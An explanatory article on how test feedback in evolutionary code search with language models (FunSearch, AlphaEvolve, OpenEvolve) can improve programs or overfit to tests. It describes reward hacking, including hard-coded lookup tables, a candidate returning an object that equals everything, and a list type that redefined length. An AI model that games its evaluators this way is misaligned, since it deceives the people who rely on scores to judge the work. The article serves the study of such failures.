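# Test feedback in evolutionary code search: when it improves programs and when it overfits to the tests

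## What is a test-feedback loop, and what does it mean to overfit the tests?

Evolutionary code search is an automated way to improve a computer program. The system keeps many versions of the program, runs each one to get a score, and has a large language model rewrite the better ones, repeating this process for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Mathematicians use it to look for unusual geometric objects, and engineers use it to make code faster. The method is limited by how well the score reflects what people want from the program, and the score usually comes from a small number of tests.

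A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a program on one chosen input and checks the output against a known answer. For example, a test for an addition function might call it on 2 and 3 and check for 5. A test-feedback loop is a cycle in which a program runs on tests and the results shape its next version. A programmer who edits, runs the tests and edits again is in such a loop, and so is a language model that receives an error message and attempts a fix. Evolutionary code search applies this loop to a population of programs rather than a single draft.

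A candidate is a program that the search produces, and the seed program is the one the search starts from. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score, the number the search tries to raise. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) also calls the evaluator a "fitness function", a term from evolutionary computing, and notes that the user typically supplies it. An evaluator can consist of unit tests or measure something else, such as running time.

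Visible tests are the tests whose results influence the search. A test is visible if the system uses its result to keep or drop candidates, even if the language model never reads the test. Held-out tests never influence the search, and people run them afterwards as a check. The intended behaviour is what the program should do on every input that matters, tested or not. Test overfitting is improvement on the visible tests that does not carry over to the intended behaviour. The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data and do badly on new data. In code search, the program fits the tests too closely, while the language model's parameters usually stay fixed.

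### Where the method came from

Evolving programs is a much older idea than language models. Genetic programming, which John Koza's books established as a field starting in 1992, scores each program in a population. It then makes the next generation by swapping pieces between the better programs and changing other pieces at random.

Automated program repair used software tests to score patches. GenProg, a repair tool that the lecture slides *Repairing Automated Repair* (UMass, 2023) date to 2009, uses no language model. It takes a buggy program, along with some tests the program passes and some it fails. According to *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by Smith, Barr and colleagues, GenProg creates random patches by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the program, runs the tests on each patched version, and gives patches that pass more tests a better chance of surviving. It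 then recombines and mutates the survivors, and stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

A model trained on human programs can propose better code edits than random ones. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from December 2023, replaced random edits with such a model (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). The system typically gave the model two earlier programs and asked for a better one, ran the result, and stored it if it produced valid output. After roughly a million samples, FunSearch had found, among other things, a larger "cap set" (a set of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any known before.

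AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, followed in May 2025. FunSearch had evolved one function of ten or twenty lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new system evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs thousands of model samples rather than millions, and can optimise several scores at once. Google has used it on data-centre scheduling and on the training of its own language models. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has since announced its general availability to cloud customers. OpenEvolve, an open-source version with the same main components, appeared within a week of the AlphaEvolve paper. Its announcement, *OpenEvolve* (Hugging Face, 2025), reports packing 26 circles into a unit square with radii that add up to 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

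### A median function that passes every test

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length, the median is the middle value after sorting. For a list of even length, it is the average of the two middle values. The person writing the evaluator supplies four tests and, without noticing, gives every list an odd length:

- median of [7] is 7
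- median of [3, 1, 2] is 2
- median of [9, 5, 1, 4, 8] is 5
- median of [10, 2, 2] is 2

The score is the share of tests that a candidate passes. The seed program returns the first number in the list, which is right only for [7], so it scores 0.25. After some rounds, the search has three candidates that all score 1.0.

```python
# Correct program
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
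    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2

# Middle-element program
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]

# Lookup table
def median(xs):
    table = {(7,): 7, (3, 1, 2): 2,
             (9, 5, 1, 4, 8): 5, (10, 2, 2): 2}
    return table.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

The middle-element program sorts the list and returns the element halfway along, so for [6, 10] it gives 10 instead of 8. The lookup table stores the four tested lists with their answers and returns 0 for anything else. Four held-out tests distinguish the programs. Two use lists of odd length, [8, 6, 7] and [1, 1, 5, 9, 9], and two use lists of even length, [6, 10] and [4, 1, 3, 2].

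| Program | Visible tests passed (of 4) | Held-out, odd length (of 2) | Held-out, even length (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle-element | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Overfitting comes in degrees. About half of the middle-element program's apparent gain over the seed holds outside the four tests, while none of the lookup table's gain does.

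The correct program ties with the others on the visible tests, so the search needs another way to choose between them. FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input and favours the shorter ones within each group. That rule would penalise the lookup table, which grows with every test, but it would also rank the middle-element program above the correct one.

Held-out tests are only a second sample of the intended behaviour, and they can miss the same errors as the first set. If the same person wrote them and again used only inputs of odd length, the middle-element program would pass all of them too.

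Smith and colleagues saw something very similar with GenProg. They started with a student's function for the median of three numbers, which passed five of six automatically generated tests and six of seven tests written by the instructor. They gave GenProg the generated tests and held back the instructor's. One of GenProg's patches passed all six visible tests but only five of the seven held-out ones, one fewer than the buggy original. The patched code returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, unless an earlier check had already handled the case. Only one visible test, (2, 0, 1), reached that rule, and there the third number happens to be the median. On (6, 2, 8), the same rule returns 8, but the median is 6.

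### Three ways a good score can mislead

The middle-element program and the lookup table are both too narrow because the tests are too narrow. The evaluator correctly found that their answers matched the right ones, but the tests didn't include an even-length list. Both programs would fail if one were added, although the lookup table would need only one more entry to pass again.

Narrowness is usually harder to see in working software. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's admin pages showed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes where JSON has double quotes. A language model wrote a test for the bug that checked one simple value. The first fix failed the test. The revised fix converted the value to JSON, showing the empty-field placeholder whenever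 the conversion failed, and it passed. The project's real test, which the model had not seen, includes a value that cannot be converted and requires that value to appear on the page anyway. This repair loop worked on one program rather than a population, and it still produced a fix tailored to a single example.

A score can also be too high by luck. Suppose the evaluator also times each median function, and timings vary by a few per cent from run to run because other processes share the machine. Among a hundred equally fast candidates, one will have the shortest measured time, and the search will keep it as the best and build on it. Its code may be correct, but its apparent speed advantage would probably disappear if it were timed again. The choice of inputs can also raise a score by luck. The middle-element program gives the right answer for [1, 4, 4, 9] because the two middle values are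 equal, so it might pass tests on a few random lists of small numbers.

People who run these searches find such cases hard to judge. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. One of them couldn't tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration" or a new strategy. Others checked the score chart to see whether the latest gains were larger than chance and rounding error could explain.

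An evaluator exploit is a program that scores well because of a fault in the evaluator, and it is a form of what AI researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the median evaluator checks only whether the candidate's answer equals the expected one. Python lets a program define new types of object and decide what "equal" means for them. A candidate could return an object that counts as equal to everything, and it would pass all four tests without sorting any numbers. It would also pass the held-out tests, including those with even-length lists, if the same evaluator checked them. More tests of the same kind therefore wouldn't catch the exploit, and someone has to repair the checking code.

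A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues encountered a similar trick when AlphaEvolve produced a new type of list that "updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, but it did not need to, because the candidate controlled the function's input.

Selection keeps any program that scores well, whatever the reason, so these failures can occur even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 anecdotes of evolutionary algorithms surprising the people who ran them. Many arose because what the experimenters asked for differed from what they thought they were asking for. In one, GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests accepted. GenProg could only delete, copy and recombine code, so it could not have planned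 this. A language model widens the range of possible exploits, and Bäuerle and colleagues found those in AlphaEvolve particularly ingenious for that reason. But the search would keep a lookup table whether the model wrote it as a deliberate shortcut or as a sincere but poor attempt at a solution.

### Pass/fail tests and graded scores

Once a candidate passes all four median tests, its score cannot rise, so the tests can no longer guide the search. Many evaluators instead return a graded score, which measures how good a result is. Georgiev and colleagues describe a network of 50 points that must contain no triangles and no loops of four. The evaluator can count the links and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape, so a slightly better network gets a slightly better score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch works best with this kind of "rich" feedback, rather than a simple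 yes or no.

A program that overfits pass/fail tests passes them all but gives wrong answers on untested inputs. With a graded score, an overfitted program may give valid answers everywhere, but its advantage shrinks or reverses on inputs the evaluator doesn't use.

FunSearch's bin-packing experiment shows how to check for overfitting. The task is to place items of various sizes, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a packing rule on generated problems of one size, then tested it on four benchmark sets, three of them with larger problems. On the set with the smallest problems, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for "best fit", a standard rule. On the set with the largest, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. The evolved rule's lead grew on larger problems, whereas overfitting to the training size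 would have narrowed it.

Some graded tasks don't allow this kind of overfitting. When the goal is one object, such as the best packing of 26 circles in a square, there are no unseen inputs, so the score measures what people want unless the evaluator makes a mistake in checking that the circles fit. Overfitting becomes possible again when the goal is a program that works for any number of circles. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in both ways, and in the more general setting they scored each program over a range of sizes, which still leaves other sizes untested. Programming contests separate the public score that entrants can see from the private score used for final judging. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studies searches on mathematical and contest tasks, and points out that a best score alone does not show whether a run found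 a new algorithm, retuned an old one, recombined familiar ideas or overfitted to the evaluator.

Searches often combine the two kinds of measure, using correctness tests to filter candidates and a graded score to rank those that pass. According to *Overview of AlphaEvolve* (Google Cloud), users provide starting code that already works correctly, and the system then improves it on performance metrics. If the four median tests were the filter and speed were the score, the middle-element program would no longer tie with the correct one. It would rank higher because it skips the check for even length and so does slightly less work. A search could therefore start from the correct program and end with the wrong one, even as the score went up.

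## How does OpenEvolve turn test results into the next program?

The user gives OpenEvolve a seed program, an evaluator and a settings file that includes a description of the task for the language model. Two comments in the seed program, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END, mark the editable region, the only part of the file that the model should change. OpenEvolve then produces and tests one new candidate in each iteration.

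### Choosing a parent

OpenEvolve stores its candidates in an archive and divides them among several islands, separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. Each iteration runs on one island. By default, OpenEvolve balances the work across the islands. The project's README for version 0.4.0 (September 2026) shows how to plug in another rule, such as always using the island with the fewest pending tasks.

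OpenEvolve then chooses a parent, the program that the model will edit. It usually picks from the best programs (exploitation), but sometimes picks more widely (exploration) because always editing the best one might limit the search to variations of a single idea. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to design faster computer systems, sets exploitation to 0.7 and exploration to 0.3. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built on OpenEvolve, explains that exploitation draws on a list of the top programs across all islands. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) models exploration as an occasional pick from every program tried so far.

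Accounts differ on the exact rule for choosing parent programs. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that their OpenEvolve runs weighted a program's score at 0.7 and its recency at 0.3. Under any of these rules, a high score gives a program more chances to become a parent.

### Building the prompt

The prompt contains the task description, the parent's code and scores, some other programs from the archive, and instructions for formatting the edit. With the README's example settings, the other programs are three of the best and two that OpenEvolve picks for variety, so that the model can borrow ideas from outside the parent's line of descent.

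The prompt can also include artifacts, OpenEvolve's term for any text or data that the evaluator returns besides its numbers. Artifacts can be error messages, compiler warnings, timing profiles or another language model's comments on the code. In the README's example, an evaluator returns 0.85 for performance and 1.0 for correctness, plus a warning about how the program uses memory. OpenEvolve copies the warning into the next prompt under the heading "Previous Execution Feedback".

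Whoever writes the evaluator decides what goes into the artifacts. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems build better AI, capped them at 20,480 bytes in its OpenEvolve runs. That would fit more than 300 failure messages of 60 characters each, or the full text of many small test suites.

### Running the candidate

The model replies with one or more edits, each giving a passage to find in the parent and its replacement. OpenEvolve applies the edits to produce the new candidate, then passes it to the evaluator. Edits should stay within the editable region, but Poudel and colleagues found a gap in how OpenEvolve enforces this.

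Some evaluators are slow, so OpenEvolve supports cascade evaluation, which tests a candidate in stages and runs the slower stages only if it passes the faster ones. Poudel and colleagues used a cascade to evolve rules for shrinking a language model's KV cache, the intermediate results that the model stores for text it has already processed. Their evaluator first checked that the candidate was valid code, then ran it on 2% of a benchmark, where it needed to score at least 45 out of 100. Candidates that passed were tested on a larger sample, 5% or 10% of the benchmark depending on the run, before entering the archive. The final score gave a quarter of the weight to the 2% sample and the rest to the larger one.

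About 12% of the programs got past the 2% sample. Testing a program took 60 to 90 seconds at that stage and 300 to 450 at the next. Taking the middle of each range, a hundred candidates would need about 12,000 seconds with the cascade and 37,500 if all of them went straight to the larger sample. But the cascade also makes a small set of tests very influential. A candidate that happened to do badly on that 2% was never run on the larger sample, even if it would have done well on most of the benchmark.

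OpenEvolve needs a single score to rank programs, but the evaluator may return several metrics. According to the README, OpenEvolve uses a value named `combined_score` if the evaluator provides one, and otherwise averages the metrics. Averaging can rank a less correct program higher. The program in the README's example averages 0.925, while another program with a perfect performance score but only 0.9 for correctness would average 0.95. A user who cares about correctness therefore needs to define `combined_score` in the evaluator.

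### Storing the result

OpenEvolve's archive follows MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into a grid by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. The default features are complexity (measured as code length) and diversity (how much a program's structure differs from that of others). With ten bins for each feature, an island's grid has 100 cells. Short programs compete with other short programs, so a longer program can stay in the archive with a lower score while later edits improve it.

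Wang and colleagues describe how OpenEvolve stores programs. It adds each new candidate to its parent's island and works out which cell the candidate belongs in. The candidate takes the cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program. Once the archive exceeds its size limit, OpenEvolve deletes the lowest-scoring programs, though never the best one or the newest.

The requirement to score *higher* matters when there are few tests. The correct median function and the middle-element program tie on the four visible tests, so if both belong in the same cell, OpenEvolve keeps whichever came first. Version 0.4.0 lets users change this rule, and the README's sample code for doing so lets a new program replace one with an equal score. The correct program could then replace the middle-element one, but the lookup table could just as easily replace the correct one later.

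Users can choose other features for the grid, including any metric their evaluator returns. With memory use as a feature, for example, the grid keeps the best program at each level. *MLS-Bench* used score and complexity as features, so weak programs competed mainly with other weak programs. The default features describe only the code, and programs that look different can still make the same mistake on an untested input.

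### Migration between islands

Islands develop separately for a while, which stops one early success from taking over the whole search. The islands are arranged in a ring, and every so often OpenEvolve copies a small share of each island's top programs to its neighbours. A copy enters the new island's grid only if it qualifies under the same rules as any other candidate.

*Let the Barbarians In* used five islands, a total population of 100 and a migration rate of 10%. If the islands were equally full, each would hold 20 programs and send copies of two. In a ring of five, no island is more than two steps from any other, so a program that keeps scoring near the top can reach all of them in two migrations. Because every island uses the same evaluator, migration spreads an overfitted program just as fast as a good idea.

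### Typical settings

People change OpenEvolve's default settings a good deal. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which compares a newer system with OpenEvolve, lists the defaults for version 0.3.2. The README for version 0.4.0 gives an example of an advanced configuration, whose values are not the defaults. The last two columns show the settings that *Let the Barbarians In* and *MLS-Bench* used, in that order.

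| Setting | Defaults, version 0.3.2 | README example, version 0.4.0 | Systems research | AI-building benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population limit | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 60 |
| Islands | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Migration interval | 50 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Model temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The migration interval, which is the number of generations between migrations, has to suit the length of the run. Each island keeps its own count of generations, so a run of 100 iterations over five islands gives each about 20. An interval of 5 then allows around four migrations, while the default of 50 allows none, and the islands would run as five separate short searches. Peng and colleagues shortened the interval in their own OpenEvolve runs for this reason.

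It isn't clear how much of this machinery is necessary. Gupta and colleagues rebuilt OpenEvolve one component at a time, starting from a simple search that always edits the best program so far. They compared 30 designs using four language models and three mathematical problems, with more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design was reliably best, and the full OpenEvolve-style versions generally ranked below simpler ones, including some that only added a little exploration to the basic search. Each problem requires finding a single mathematical object, so the comparison measures how high a score each search reached, not whether islands and grids make programs more likely to work on new inputs.

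The evidence on archive size is also mixed. When Wang and colleagues gave the search more computing time, a limit of 10,000 programs led to better final results than much smaller limits. Gupta and colleagues found no significant gain from choosing parents from a longer list of top programs. Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues changed how many programs the system stores, while Gupta and colleagues changed how many it treats as the best.

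### What selection and the prompt reveal about the tests

OpenEvolve uses test results in both selection and prompting. Selection uses only the score, which affects which programs become parents, appear in prompts as examples, and stay in the archive. The prompt also lets the model read the scores and any artifacts when it writes the next program.

Selection gives the model indirect information about the tests, because the model keeps receiving code that did well on them. If a program returns the right answer for [10, 2, 2] by accident, selection can preserve the code that produced it through many rounds of edits, even though the model has never seen the list.

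A score in the prompt gives the model a little more information. With four equally weighted tests, the score can take only five values, and from 0.75 the model can infer that one test failed but not which one. An artifact can give it far more. If the evaluator reports that `median([9, 5, 1, 4, 8])` returned 8 and should have returned 5, the model has the test's input and expected output, and could copy them into a lookup table.

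The messages that help most with debugging also tend to reveal the most about the tests. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, part of its guide to AlphaEvolve, recommends specific, actionable and concise feedback, and gives "evaluation failed" as a poor example. For the median function, a specific message would include the list and the correct answer. An evaluator could instead report that the function fails on an unsorted list of five numbers, which points to the bug without revealing the answer.

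Error text can also leak test data. A candidate for the median task could raise an error whose message contains its input list, and an evaluator that forwards error messages would then include that list in the next prompt. To prevent candidates from sending back facts about the evaluation data, such as summary statistics, Peng and colleagues' AgenticEvolve returns the type of error and its location in the program after a crash, but withholds printed output and the full error report. Restricting the text limits what reaches the prompt, but selection still favours whatever passes the same tests.

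### Two iterations on the median function

The median example, whose seed program returns the first number in the list, shows both routes. In this version, the evaluator now also returns the first failure as an artifact. The example assumes a language model much weaker than current ones, because a current model would probably write a correct median function straight away.

In iteration 1, the prompt contains the seed program, its score of 0.25 and a message that `median([3, 1, 2])` returned 3 instead of 2. The model changes the function to return the last number in the list, which is 2 in this test. The new program passes three of the four tests. It is almost exactly as long as the seed, so it may land in the same cell. If it does, it replaces the seed because its score is higher.

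```python
# Seed program
def median(xs):
    return xs[0]

# Iteration 1: last-number program
def median(xs):
    return xs[-1]
```

In iteration 2, OpenEvolve chooses the last-number program as the parent because of its score. The message now includes the failed test, in which `median([9, 5, 1, 4, 8])` returned 8 instead of 5. The model then writes the middle-element program, which sorts the list and takes the element halfway along.

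| Program | [7], answer 7 | [3, 1, 2], answer 2 | [9, 5, 1, 4, 8], answer 5 | [10, 2, 2], answer 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 7 | 3 (wrong) | 9 (wrong) | 10 (wrong) | 0.25 |
| Last-number | 7 | 2 | 8 (wrong) | 2 | 0.75 |
| Middle-element | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |

The same message could have led somewhere worse. In [9, 5, 1, 4, 8] the answer is the second number, so the model might have patched the last-number program like this:

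```python
def median(xs):
    if len(xs) == 5:
        return xs[1]
    return xs[-1]
```

The patched program also scores 1.0. On the four held-out tests from earlier, it gets only [8, 6, 7] right, by luck, because the last number, 7, is also the median. The middle-element program gets two right. OpenEvolve would treat the two programs as equally good, and which one it kept would depend on their cells and order of arrival.

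Without the failure message, this patch would have been hard to find. The model's input would have shown that one test was failing, but not that the test used five numbers or that the answer was in second place. It would also have contained less evidence that sorting was the missing step.

### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

Because the evaluator gave partial credit, the search was able to reach the middle-element program through an incorrect one. With a strict pass/fail score, the seed and the last-number program would both have scored zero, so selection would not have favored either.

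Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* tells AlphaEvolve users to return the number or percentage of tests passed. For example, a program that passes four out of five tests should get 0.8. If the evaluator returns no score, AlphaEvolve ignores the program and loses whatever was useful in it. Google calls partial credit a "gradient signal", meaning that small improvements in the code raise the score slightly. It says this speeds up the search but gives no measurements.

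Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends partial credit for some kinds of failure but not others. It divides evaluation into three gates. The first gives a huge fixed penalty to code with syntax errors or security violations. The second runs unit tests and gives credit in proportion to the share passed. The third runs performance tests on programs that are safe and correct.

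The advice assumes that a program which passes more tests is closer to being right. That holds if the tests cover different parts of the task and each part can be fixed separately. The median tests show how it can fail. Consider a program that sorts the list but is off by one place:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2 - 1]
```

It passes only [7] and [10, 2, 2], so it scores 0.5. Deleting the "- 1" would turn it into the middle-element program. The last-number program has no step that finds a middle value, but it scores 0.75 because three of the four lists happen to end in their median. Here the fraction of tests passed depends more on the choice of lists than on how much work the program still needs.

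Partial credit can reward special cases in the same way. Each entry added to a lookup table raises the score by 0.25, the same as a real fix for one list. A strict pass/fail score would give no credit for the first three entries, though it would still accept the finished table. Partial credit therefore lets the search build either the lookup table or the correct program in small steps.

The MAP-Elites grid may keep the off-by-one program, because that program is longer than the last-number program and may fall in a different cell. A later iteration could then fix it, but only if OpenEvolve selects it as a parent despite its lower score.

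### How other systems use feedback

Other systems combine the score and the text in different ways. GEPA puts more weight on language. According to Pelleriti and colleagues, it draws natural-language lessons from earlier attempts and uses them to guide new edits. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that uses feedback at several points. One of its rules for choosing parents multiplies a term based on the score by 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of offspring a program already has, so a program with four offspring is a fifth as likely to be chosen as an equally good one with none. The prompt shows text feedback and whichever metrics the evaluator makes public, and every few generations a model summarises what has worked and adds its recommendations to later prompts. ShinkaEvolve also uses the scores to decide which language model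 to call, favouring models whose edits have brought large improvements. AlphaEvolve tries to maximise an overall score, and also takes separate sub-scores and written "insights" that it adds to later prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, AlphaEvolve also saves the best *solution* found so far, such as a particular arrangement of circles, and lets later programs start from it, whereas OpenEvolve passes on only the code and its feedback. A new program in OpenEvolve therefore has to find a good arrangement again unless the code already contains one.

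## When does feeding back test results improve the code?

A test-feedback loop usually raises the score on its own tests, so only gains on held-out tests are good evidence that the code improved. Even those gains may not come from the feedback, because a loop calls the language model many times and some of the extra attempts would have succeeded without feedback.

### Gains on tests outside the loop

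Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, tested a simple loop in which a language model writes a Java program and then repairs it. They ran it ten times with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval-X benchmark. They used each problem's example tests to guide the repairs and measured the results on its validation tests, which stayed hidden until the end.

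The tool first compiles the program and sends any errors back to the model. Next it runs the example tests and returns each failing test along with a record of where the program failed. It then checks the code for common flaws without running it, and finally generates extra tests. The model gets up to five retries in each loop.

| Feedback added | Problems solved (mean of 10 runs) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
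| None (single attempt) | 117.5 | |
| Compiler errors | 125.3 | 7.8 |
| Example tests | 130.4 | 5.1 |
| Code-quality checks | 130.5 | 0.1 |
| Tests written by the model | 132.5 | 2.0 |
| Tests from EvoSuite | 132.6 | 0.1 |

A repair that fitted only the example tests would have failed the validation tests and not been included in these counts. So on about five problems, or 3% of the benchmark, feedback from the example tests led to a repair that also worked on hidden tests. Compiler errors helped more, and they contain no information about the tests. EvoSuite, an automatic test generator, added almost nothing. It records whatever the program currently does as the expected answer, so its tests can't show that the program is wrong.

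The baseline was a single call to the model, which uses far less computation than the full loop. Ravi and colleagues also report that at least one of ten runs solved a given problem 76% of the time with single calls and 90% of the time with the loop. But by default their tool starts with the model's randomness at zero and raises it when errors persist. The loop's attempts may therefore have been more varied than the baseline's, which would raise its score on this measure even if the feedback were useless.

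Evolutionary search has produced larger gains on unseen problems. In *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues (2026) combined OpenEvolve with CheckMate, an evaluator that checks a candidate program's answers against a formal list of rules. They applied this system to two configuration problems from Siemens and a scheduling problem from the steel company voestalpine. One problem is to place objects in cabinets and cabinets in rooms, subject to limits on capacity, ownership and order.

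Each search began with an empty program and ran for 50 to 100 iterations, using GPT-5 for 60% of the model calls and GPT-5-mini for the rest. CheckMate ran every candidate program on training instances, which are specific cases of the problem. When a candidate failed, the next prompt could include the instance, the type of failure and a suggested repair. Semmelrock and colleagues ran four searches per problem and tested the best program from each on separate instances. They compared the results with those of standard general-purpose solvers, which had ten minutes per instance.

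| Problem | Training instances | Test instances | Solved by evolved programs | Solved by standard solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House configuration | 15 | 36 | 100% | 28% |
| Combined configuration | 25 | 79 | 82–89% | 65% |
| Job scheduling | 15 | 36 | 100% | 61% |

The ranges run from the weakest of the four programs to the strongest, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky search. Many test instances were also much larger than any in training. The house problem had up to about 5,000 objects in training and 30,000 in testing, so a program that only worked at the training sizes would have failed on the larger instances. The best house program took 0.08 seconds on average, and each search cost at most €20.

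Results on the combined configuration problem were more mixed. The weakest evolved program solved 96% of the hard test instances but only 63% of the easy ones, all of which the standard solver solved. The comparison was with general-purpose solvers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The same model might have written equally good programs without seeing any failure messages. Semmelrock and colleagues left testing each component separately to future work.

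*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) reports a large improvement, though it was measured on visible tests. The study took the 32 problems that four models had failed most often, out of 450 from the programming site LeetCode, and gave each model up to ten attempts. After each failure, the model saw its earlier programs and the feedback on them. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 in a single attempt, but with feedback it solved about 69% within ten attempts at the settings the study adopted.

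LeetCode's tests supplied the feedback and also decided when a program was correct, so the success measure is not independent. The programs are unlikely to have succeeded by memorising the tests, since each problem had several hundred and a wrong-answer message revealed only one. A more serious concern is that some of the improvement may have come from retrying alone. Zhang and Kothari chose problems that the models had failed, so some fresh attempts would probably have succeeded without feedback. For three of the four models, they also raised the randomness setting from 0.1 for the single attempts to 0.9 for the loop. They did not compare the loop with ten independent attempts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from feedback.

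### Independent samples at equal cost

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made that kind of comparison for evolutionary search. Their simplest baseline generates many separate programs with the model and keeps the best. The prompts contain no scores or earlier programs, so test results affect only the final choice. A second baseline works in rounds. After each round, it picks three programs at random, regardless of score, from those that ran successfully and puts them in the next prompt with their scores.

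Each baseline had the same budget as a more elaborate system, which was ShinkaEvolve for the first two tasks in the table. For the machine learning competitions, it was AIDE, a code-evolution system built for such contests. The last two columns show the number of problems on which each baseline matched or beat the more elaborate system.

| Task | Budget | Independent samples | Sampling in rounds |
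|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs per problem | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the first two tasks, choosing parents by score was not clearly better than much simpler methods. The evidence about OpenEvolve is weaker. Gideoni and colleagues got it to run on six of the nine mathematical problems, where its average rank among the four methods was 3.08, but it used different language models from the others. They also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem because of the cost.

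In the machine learning competitions, however, programs almost never ran on the first try, often because of a small detail in the data, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both baselines debug each program using its error messages. Even then, independent sampling lost to AIDE on eight of the ten competitions. Sampling in rounds beat independent sampling on seven, which suggests that seeing earlier working programs helped.

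Human-written information in the prompt can matter as much as the search. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing result in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in one of three with a minimal prompt. Both baselines did worse with those hints than without them, so a prompt tuned for one system can make a comparison unfair in either direction.

Selection also works badly when scores are noisy. In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues searched for programs that answer competition maths questions by calling a small language model several times. The searches chose programs using 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times, and the researchers then tested the winners on questions from 2025. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every automated search, compared with about 5% for a simple majority vote over several answers. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that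 can't fully explain the drop, because the winners were also less accurate than first measured when the researchers reran them ten times on the 2024 questions.

### A placebo for test feedback

Equal-cost comparisons test a whole search method. To test the content of the feedback, researchers need to change what the messages reveal while keeping the rest of the loop the same. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) did this with a placebo in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They evolved tests rather than programs. The model reads a programming problem and writes inputs meant to expose faulty programs that people had submitted.

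The loop has three rounds. In the later rounds, real feedback lists the model's earlier inputs, the faulty programs each one caught, and the faulty programs still uncaught. The placebo uses the same prompt format, number of rounds and amount of history. It also reports the same number of caught programs and keeps the highest counts of catches per input. But it shuffles which input caught which program, so the model can't learn what made a particular input effective.

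Liang and colleagues scored the finished tests on faulty programs that had not been used in the feedback. They counted a test only if several accepted programs gave the same answer to it. The table gives the percentage of faulty programs caught, first on 114 problems and then on another 138.

| Model and problem set | Independent samples | Placebo | Real feedback | Real minus placebo (95% interval) |
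|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 114 problems | 23.6 | 17.4 | 17.5 | +0.1 (−1.6 to 1.8) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 114 problems | 21.2 | 24.4 | 23.9 | −0.5 (−2.1 to 1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 138 problems | 42.4 | 31.0 | 33.0 | +2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 138 problems | 49.9 | 54.4 | 54.7 | +0.3 (−1.4 to 2.0) |

The placebo had nearly the same effects as real feedback. With either one, the newer model did better and the older one did worse. Most of the change must therefore have come from something the two conditions shared, such as the multi-round format, the history of earlier inputs or the rough information about progress.

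The result is inconclusive on whether the detailed feedback helps. Before running the second set, Liang and colleagues decided to count a difference as an important advantage only if it lay clearly above 2 points, and as unimportant only if it lay entirely within 2 points of zero. Neither model's difference met either standard. The older model's 2-point gain also disappeared when they compared equal numbers of usable inputs from each condition.

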